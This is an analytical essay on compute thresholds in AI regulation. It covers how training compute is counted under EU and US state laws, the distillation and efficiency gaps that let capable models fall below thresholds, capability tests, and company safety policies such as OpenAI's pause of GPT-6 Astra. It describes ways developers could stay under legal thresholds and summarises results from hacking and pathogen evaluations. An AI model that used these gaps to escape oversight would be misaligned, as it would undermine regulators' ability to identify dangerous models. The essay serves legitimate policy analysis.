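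The formula covers the main training run, known as pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Developers also use compute before and after this run, for example to generate artificial training data, fine-tune the model on particular tasks, or run experiments they later abandon. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for what to include, and that published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run.

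The AI Act instead uses the cumulative total. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For the lower threshold, they count only compute used directly to change the model's parameters.

#### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. If the data is not publicly accessible, developers must count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for samples they discard. A company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it could not have picked the ten without making the others. The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, since developers may be unable to tell that data apart from other text on the internet.

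Counting discarded synthetic tokens can determine whether the Act covers a model. Suppose a company trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Half a trillion of those tokens are synthetic, selected from 2.5 trillion that the company generated privately with another model of the same size. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, because the model only has to make predictions, so this adds 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the company had to count only the synthetic tokens it kept, the total would be 9.3 × 10^24, and the presumption would not apply.

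#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to use the approaches that succeeded. California's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, explicitly counts the compute used for reinforcement learning.

The Commission's counting rules do not mention reinforcement learning by name. The compute that updates the model's parameters clearly counts, but the compute used to train a separate reward model, which scores the model's attempts at problems, does not. It is less certain whether the compute used to generate the attempts counts, and this can be a large amount because a model may try each problem many times. The attempts closely resemble private synthetic data and contribute to the model's capabilities, so the better reading is that developers should count them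 all, including the failures.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the scaling laws describe pre-training compute, that developers fine-tune models too often to repeat the calculation each time, and that the extra compute is small. In the data they cite, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% if a small robotics model is excluded. But they wrote in 2024, before companies began to use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, so their last argument is now much weaker. The developer of the example model could reach California's threshold by using another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, and a count limited to pre-training would include none of it.

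#### Discarded runs and borrowed weights

Developers do not have to count compute spent on experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them. If a company tries out a training technique on small models and then uses what it learned to train a large one, only the large run counts. By the same reasoning, a failed training run should not count if the company starts again from scratch. If the second attempt starts from the first run's partly trained weights, the compute used to produce them counts, because the new model keeps the results of that training. Safety testing does not count, so companies are not penalised for doing more of it.

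The same rule applies to merged models, which developers can make by averaging the weights of two models. Under the guidelines, a merged model's compute is the sum of the compute used for both originals. If each original was trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the merged model would have 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and be over the threshold, although neither original was.

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. The guidelines do not count the compute used to train the larger model, although they do count the compute used to train the parents of a merged model. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. One trillion of those tokens were generated privately by a model with a trillion parameters, which adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 8 × 10^24, which is below 10^25 even if training the larger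 model took 10^26. This difference in treatment is hard to defend if the aim is to count everything that contributes to capability. A practical reason for it may be that a developer often cannot know how much compute went into another company's model.

#### Rounding and margins of error

Developers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%. A company that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission expects companies to keep monitoring their compute use and to notify it if the total later exceeds the threshold.

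Heim and Koessler think the exact method of measuring compute is not critical because the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold each year. This reasoning holds for the most advanced models, which soon far exceed a fixed threshold, but it holds less well for a smaller company whose model is close to the threshold and which has to decide whether to notify regulators.

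The US laws count "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. Nearly all training now uses floating-point arithmetic, but a developer that switched to integers might be able to argue that its operations do not count under the AI Act. Using lower-precision numbers would not reduce the count, because the guidelines treat a low-precision operation the same as any other.

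### When another company modifies the model

The Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's development, so the compute total grows as the developer does more work on it. If every other company that adapted the model also became its legal provider, the rules would cover thousands of businesses that fine-tune models for their own products. The guidelines therefore normally treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

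For the example model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. Very few companies adapt models on this scale. A company that did would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk. If the original model were an ordinary general-purpose one, the company would only have to document its own changes and data.

Developers do not always publish their training compute. Under the guidelines, a company that does not know the original model's figure and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold as its limit instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. In the example, this is less than a third of the limit that would apply if the company knew the true figure, so a company planning a large modification has good reason to ask the developer for it.

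California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set a fixed limit, treating a covered model as a new one once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. If the original model was trained with 10^26 operations, this is close to the European limit of one third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 10^27, the European limit would be about eleven times higher than California's. The Commission defends its relative limit on the grounds that training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

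Under SB 53, by contrast, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to modify another company's model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It would become a provider in the EU, because that is more than a third of the original compute, but on a natural reading it would not be a frontier developer in California.

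The European test can also miss gradual changes. If five companies modified a model in turn, each using a quarter of the original compute, the final version would have taken more than twice the original compute, but none of the five would have crossed the one-third threshold. The Commission could still intervene because the threshold is only indicative. The underlying question is whether a company has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and officials would have to examine the model itself to answer it.

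## How well does training compute track capability and danger?

Regulators who use a compute threshold assume that more compute means more capability, and that more capability means more risk. The first assumption still holds over large differences in compute, and nobody expects a model trained with 10^22 FLOP to rival one trained with 10^26. But most thresholds in current laws are 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and within that narrow range compute is now a much weaker guide to a model's abilities than it was in 2023.

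### Evidence for the link

Some of the best evidence comes from pretraining loss, a model's prediction error after its main training run. In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

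Scaling laws connect training compute to loss as long as the training method stays the same. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest chat model when it came out in 2025, had a lower loss than the earlier GPT-4o (about 0.876 against 0.904) and a higher score on a general capability index (137 against 127). Supporters of compute thresholds would predict both results.

In 2024, the publication Transformer wrote that the most capable language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. It cited GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 as models with roughly equal abilities and similar amounts of training compute.

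The capability index also reveals a problem. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, gives these figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four and still scores 12 points below o3. Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pre-training and whose effect the pre-training loss does not measure. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

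This is a stronger objection to loss than to training compute. California's count explicitly includes reinforcement learning, and the EU's probably does too, so a legal total would cover at least some of the training that separates o3 from GPT-4o. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more or less ability than one used for pre-training, so two models with the same total could differ a lot in ability depending on how their developers divided it. Developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders cannot easily check.

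### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, for example by choosing better data or changing the model's design. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 FLOP in about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3). That time depends heavily on the assumed rate.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to go from 10^26 to 10^25 | Compute needed after three years |
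|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Fivefold | 1.4 years | 8 × 10^23 |
| Tenfold | 1 year | 10^23 |

Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, according to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold each year, a developer could match Grok 3 in December 2026 with about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is far below California's threshold and only just above the EU's.

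As training becomes more efficient, increasingly capable models can stay under a fixed compute threshold. The Biden order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a developer who stayed just under that threshold three years later could build a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 2023.

Real examples suggest that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen fast, though none measures the fall cleanly. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from late 2024, compares the original GPT-4, which it describes as having 1.8 trillion parameters, with 8-billion-parameter models that matched it on key benchmarks 18 months later. By the standard formula, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than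 a tenth of the EU's threshold.

In *Small models, big threats*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) looked for the same trend in data on more than 5,000 openly available models. Puri averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks and examined how large a model had to be to reach a given average. The size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The highest average in the data was 52%.

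In both cases, the compute needed may have fallen more slowly than the number of parameters, because developers often train small models on far more data per parameter. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned some models to do well on these benchmarks without making them much more useful.

Progress may have sped up in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. It finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Larger training runs could explain some of this. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks that gains in "compute efficiency" are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If that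 is right, a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed may be too low an estimate for 2026.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the figures to support a proposal that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss has an advantage over compute for this purpose because it falls when a developer trains more efficiently, while a count of operations does not change. Kaplan welcomed the data but pointed out several weaknesses besides loss's failure to reflect reinforcement learning. A developer can shift the number by changing how it organises training or formats the test. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model capable. A legislature that replaced compute with loss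 would face all of these problems.

### Distillation

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, partly because a model has to attempt a problem many times before it finds an approach that works. Distillation can take much less because a second model can train on the successful solutions without repeating the search.

Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes 100 billion tokens of worked solutions. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on those tokens takes another 1.8 × 10^22. If the smaller model was first pre-trained on 10 trillion ordinary tokens, its total is about 1.9 × 10^24, less than a fifth of the EU's threshold and less than a fiftieth of California's. This distillation accounts for only about 5% of the total, but it may provide most of the model's skill at the kinds of problems solved in those tokens.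 The smaller model will probably be weaker than the larger one on other kinds of problems.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models. According to the Center for Data Innovation, amendments in March 2026 removed that clause when the state adopted California's language, and Illinois uses the same threshold. A company could therefore distil a frontier model into one that is nearly as good at finding software flaws, and the new model would not count as a frontier model in any of the three states if its own training stayed under 10^26 operations. The company that trained the larger model would still be a frontier developer because of that model, but an unrelated company that trained on its published outputs might have no duties.

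The gap is narrower in the EU, where the Commission can designate such a model, but it would first have to notice it.

Developers can also shrink a model by quantization, which stores its weights less precisely, or by pruning, which removes weights that contribute little. These methods are less of a legal problem under the EU's cumulative count, because the smaller version reuses the original's weights and so presumably carries its compute total. But they do change who can run the model and on what hardware.

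### Computation after training

A model can also become more capable after training ends if its user lets it work for longer. One simple method is to have it try the same problem repeatedly. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 60 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. In practice the gain is smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The user must also be able to recognise a success, which is hard for a legal brief but easy for a program meant to break into a computer, since it either works or doesn't.

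Inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model, can be tiny compared with training compute. For a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 100,000 tokens per attempt, 60 attempts take about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a hundred-millionth of California's threshold. Yet extra tokens helped models considerably on the simulated corporate network that Anterola and colleagues describe.

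Counts of training compute exclude the compute a model uses at inference, when it answers a query. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the EU's AI Act, the Biden order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them addresses inference. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. The hundredfold saving is an illustration, and no experiment supports that particular figure. The amount of training that extra inference can replace varies by task, and a model that lacks a piece of knowledge may not find it however long it works.

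Soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, Hyperdimensional's essay concluded that neither o1-preview nor o1-mini would have counted as a covered model under SB 1047, although the bill was meant to regulate the next generation of frontier models. Transformer acknowledged at about the same time that such models might fall below a threshold, and suggested that lawmakers could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning or even inference.

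A law can count the compute used for reinforcement learning, as California's does. Inference compute is much harder to use in a rule that decides which models a law covers, because the developer does not decide how long each customer will run the model. A total that grows with every question would depend mainly on the model's popularity, and a company could not estimate it before training starts.

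Governments could instead supervise inference as it happens, through the cloud companies that run the models. Ansari rates twenty ways to do this and finds that the technology for fifteen is already in commercial use. The methods work reasonably well if the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and few would cover a model running on somebody's laptop. Ansari also notes that inspecting individual queries intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording large training runs does.

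### The RAND study of small models

A person can do a good deal of harm with AI models run on a laptop. Puri's study estimated how much computation one person would need for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud, and deepfakes. It considered only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

Puri took the scale of each campaign from a real case, such as a disinformation campaign around Brexit that involved roughly 50,000 to 100,000 posts. Puri then divided each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, and measured the computation needed to generate each piece on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip that US export controls do not cover. A Monte Carlo simulation varied uncertain details such as the size of the model and the length of the messages. One V100 or one high-end Apple desktop computer could supply the computation in most of the estimates. Ten V100s, which cost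 thousands of dollars second-hand, could supply more than the upper estimate for every campaign.

For comparison, Puri measured five ordinary uses of AI: recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing customer service calls, detecting spam and training a recommendation system. Each needed more computation than any of the harmful campaigns. The computation used for a single biomedical experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. A limit strict enough to stop the abuse would therefore also stop much research and business.

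These estimates are mostly about running models, while the thresholds in AI laws apply to training them, but the same difficulty arises there. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data takes 4.2 × 10^23. To cover both, the EU would have to lower its systemic-risk threshold most of the way to 10^23, its threshold for general-purpose models. Small companies and some university groups would then have to assess systemic risks.

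Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry out the campaigns successfully, but the paper cites suggestive experiments. In one, a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. In others, people could identify fake images or audio only about 60% of the time.

The harms Puri studied are also mostly different from those that frontier laws address. A fraud that costs a company millions of dollars falls far short of SB 53's $1 billion threshold. The study is therefore strong evidence that compute thresholds cannot deal with everyday abuse, which their supporters mostly accept, but weaker evidence about catastrophes. Puri says an attacker might need only minimal compute to design a deadly pathogen, but does not estimate how much. Specialised biological models are the most likely exception to the rule that danger requires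 a large training run, and the Biden order set a much lower threshold for them.

### Anthropic's proposal and David Sacks's objection

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposed federal rules for developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The rules would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the company wanted governments to be able to stop the release of models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The framework also acknowledged that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

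In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the bill translated the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The next day David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the bill in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?". He wrote that some of its ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces the opening of the post.

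Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that compliance would cost smaller firms and independent developers relatively more, which would favour the best-funded laboratories. The article puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

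On compute alone, Sacks has a point. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million in chip rental, which many startups can afford. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold of 10^25 would cover more.

But the framework's financial conditions address most of the objection. A startup with $50 million in revenue and a research budget of $100 million would have no duties under it, however much compute it used. If the bill keeps those conditions, it would apply to startups only once they had grown large. Sacks may mean this by "eventually", but a company with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue can presumably pay for a safety assessment.

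Safety advocates, by contrast, criticized the draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that outside evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53, and would never let the department set safety standards. A lower threshold would cover more models, but the duties it triggered could still be weaker than these critics wanted.

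Sacks and Anthropic were also partly arguing about different things. Sacks asked whether 10^25 still marks the frontier. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise as training runs grow, while one meant to cover every model above some dangerous level of ability has to fall as algorithms improve. Transformer described this conflict in 2024 but did not resolve it. Measured by ability, Anthropic's proposal is not especially strict. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the abilities that took 10^26 FLOP when the Biden order appeared would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in late 2026, so a threshold of 10^25 would still be less strict than the order was when it was new.

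### Most Claude models fall below 10^26

Four days after Sacks's second intervention, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Some used considerably less. The figures include reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026).

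The disclosure matters because some of the models had advanced the frontier. Every company sells small, cheap versions alongside its best models, so it would mean little if most of the models were of that kind. A state law with a threshold of 10^26 would not treat the ones that advanced the frontier as frontier models, although they were among the most capable in the world when they came out.

According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish concluded that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude models need. McCandlish also found that compute tracks the advance of the frontier less closely than people expected, because much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. In McCandlish's view, capabilities may improve faster as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly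 grow. McCandlish still regards compute as an essential input, but concluded that rules should also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face break-in outside the law. That may be part of the reason, but Anthropic does not know how much compute other companies use. Most of SB 53's reporting categories would not have applied anyway, because there was no known death or injury.

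Anthropic has commercial reasons to advertise its efficiency, but the disclosure does not obviously serve its interests as a regulated company. McCandlish accepted that publishing the information would help competitors. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so a threshold of 10^25 would probably extend regulation to more Claude models than other developers' models.

Outsiders have had to guess which models McCandlish meant. In a comment on the LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov suggested that several versions of Claude Opus fell below 10^26, while the larger Mythos and Fable models exceeded it. If so, Anthropic's most capable models also used the most compute, and the proxy still works within the company. It may be less reliable for comparing models from different companies. If leading models elsewhere really use about 10^27, some Claude models have competed with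 them on less than a tenth of the compute.

Nesov had estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for the pre-training of one generation of Opus, and now considered a figure about a quarter as large. An official who relied on outside estimates would have misclassified those models under California's compute threshold. This strengthens the case for making developers report their own figures.

Some proposed international agreements would slow AI by monitoring large collections of chips. backslashN thought these agreements would be weaker if frontier models need fewer operations than people believed, because a smaller, unmonitored collection could produce a dangerous model sooner. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guessed that training Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods could cut this to a third, which would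 still be about 10^26 FLOP.

### Hooker's critique and the rough filter

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against writing a fixed amount of compute into law. As Ansari summarises her argument, such thresholds are shortsighted because they assume a stable relationship between training compute and capability that the evidence does not support. Risk does not consistently rise with compute either, so a model trained with more compute may be less dangerous than one trained with less. Much also depends on how people use a model after training.

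Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this, because they think a threshold only has to identify which models to test, and a rough ranking is good enough for that. Transformer added that the alternatives were worse, because the number of users, a model's demonstrated impact and the money spent on it all correlated less well with performance than compute did, and regulators could measure many of them only after release. Ansari, who is more sympathetic to Hooker, also concludes that compute remains useful as a first screen.

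A first screen can flag some harmless models and still be useful, but a dangerous model that it misses may never be tested. The defence therefore depends on the threshold being low enough to include nearly every model worth testing. In 2024 it was reasonable to believe this of 10^26, since few if any models had reached it and the most capable models were also the largest. According to McCandlish, 10^26 is no longer low enough.

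On the thresholds that American states have adopted, the newer evidence favours Hooker. A screen that misses some of the year's most capable models fails at the one purpose its defenders gave it. The evidence does not show that compute has stopped being informative, since the Claude models in question were still expensive to train and nothing in the disclosure suggests that a hobbyist could have made them. A threshold of 10^25, limited to large companies, would probably have covered most of them, though it might have missed a few, because "considerably less" than 10^26 could mean less than 10^25. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets about two years of better algorithms, and less if the acceleration of 2026 continues.

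## Can tests of capability replace compute?

A capability test could have identified the Claude models that advanced the frontier on less than 10^26 FLOP, because it measures what a model can do regardless of how it was trained. It could also identify a small model that gained its skill through distillation, and clear a large one that has no dangerous capabilities. Capability is a closer proxy for risk than compute is, because regulators who test for capability don't have to infer it from compute. They still have to infer risk from capability, and no test of a model shows who will use it, how long its safeguards will hold or how well its targets can defend themselves.

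Capability tests are less convenient to use in law than compute thresholds. Two engineers who add up a model's training compute will get similar answers, but *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that nobody can establish a model's performance at dangerous tasks with the same certainty. A statute that relied on tests would have to name a test or appoint somebody to choose one. It would also have to set a passing score, limit the tools and time the model gets, and specify who runs the test.

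### Tests that rank models and tests for danger

General benchmarks, such as the very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath, rank models by broad ability. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help with one particular harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, describes one called TroubleshootingBench. Biologists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, including details not available online. They then introduced errors, described the failed result and asked what had gone wrong. Somebody trying to grow a pathogen would run into similar failures, and textbooks often don't explain how to fix them. Astra scored 48% on the 156 questions, compared with 36.4% for the 80th percentile of twelve human experts.

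A model that ranks higher overall is not necessarily more dangerous in every field. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra the world's most intelligent model. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on two hacking tests and two biology tests.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | Break into current software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
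| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program behaves without its source code, in four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| AAV capsid packaging | Predict which variants of a virus shell will assemble (1 is a perfect ranking) | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Answer questions about human pathogens | 66.5% | 65.9% |

Astra was far better at hacking but no better at these two biology tests, although it improved on some others. A law that inferred danger from overall rank would have treated Astra as much more dangerous in both fields. General benchmarks are more useful for deciding which models to test more closely, which is how regulators use compute now.

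### High-impact capabilities and the moving frontier

The EU's AI Act already classifies models by capability, by testing whether they have "high-impact capabilities" relative to other models. The Act calls for evaluation with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but the definition doesn't specify a benchmark or score. An annex lists seven criteria for the European Commission to consider when it designates a model as having systemic risk, including the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users.

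The compute presumption means officials don't have to apply this definition to most large models, but they would have to apply it to a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. They would have to choose benchmarks, run them on that model and on the best models from other companies, and defend treating a gap of, say, three points as a match.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as general-purpose ones whose performance is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". A regulator could look up the best result from a year ago and cover every model that now matches or beats it. Nobody would have to amend the threshold as the technology improved, and a developer could not avoid it by training more efficiently.

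But a relative definition measures how a model compares with others, which can change while the danger stays the same. Suppose a model can break into a fully updated browser in 2026 but is more than a year behind the best models by 2028. It would drop out of the category even if it could still find flaws just as well. Applying the definition also requires knowing the state of the art, and the best model may be one a company has not yet released or announced.

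*Legal Considerations* describes how a law on frontier models could aim to regulate unfamiliar models, which would justify removing each one from the category once officials understood it. The US Toxic Substances Control Act similarly has special rules for any "new chemical substance", meaning one that is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list, because regulators do not yet know what it might do. If a law on frontier models worked this way, well-understood models known to be dangerous would need a separate rule.

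The Center for Data Innovation wants a definition tied more closely to danger. It proposes that Congress direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to consult industry and write one based on the capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address. Officials would probably start with the thresholds that AI companies have written for themselves.

### Thresholds in company policies

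METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company policies and finds capability thresholds in nine. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes these policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers only to describe their thresholds, while signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must make theirs measurable and include at least one level that the model has not reached. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit both SB 53 and the Code.

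Anterola and colleagues set the thresholds of three companies side by side in July 2026. The table paraphrases them.

| Company | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage; a higher level concerns novel weapons |
| OpenAI | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: does this against many very well-defended systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process without people |
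| Google DeepMind | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

Google DeepMind's thresholds refer to consequences, so applying them properly requires a model of expected harm, while OpenAI's describe what an AI system can do. A system could therefore reach OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks without reaching Google's threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy left its cyber threshold undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped it. OpenAI's policy required safeguards for GPT-5.5, even though Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step simulated attack more often. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that could require safeguards for Mythos Preview, though the company could still choose to take precautions.

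The companies keep revising these documents. Google DeepMind (2025) updated its framework in April 2026 to add "tracked capability levels" in certain fields, and Anthropic put version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect in July.

Much of the wording in companies' capability thresholds is too loose for a statute. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's High level for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat, or all of them. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that its own threshold for novel weapons, taken "at face value", would already cover Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models. It called this a very literal reading that did not match the risks it had in mind, and concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated version of the threshold. A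 company can interpret its own policy by its purpose and fix the wording later, but a regulator who treated a statute that way would risk losing in court.

Anthropic reaches one of its thresholds when AI's help with research makes capabilities improve twice as fast, so the threshold isn't really about any one model. In an amended prospectus of November 10, the company said it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A system card dated the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that these can both be true because the system card assessed only Mythos 5.2, while the prospectus took account of the progress that Anthropic expected its research to make. No test of Mythos 5.2 could have confirmed that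 forecast, so a law on this risk would have to measure the company's progress.

### GPT-6 Astra: from the wording to the decision

The Critical level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows how a company gets from a sentence to a decision. At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model. At Critical, it needs them during development too. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things without human help:

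- find previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, "in many hardened real-world critical systems", and write working attacks that use them
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal

"Hardened" means engineers have added extra defences. OpenAI adopted this wording in April 2025. AI Lab Watch thought the bar sounded "extremely high", but a model reached it less than a year and a half later.

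On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Without waiting for a final finding, it paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security rules, and it extended its monitoring. Eleven days later, many of these workloads were still paused, and monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute used by the work it covered, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

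The tests went from artificial to realistic. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the official fix, and has to produce a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried.

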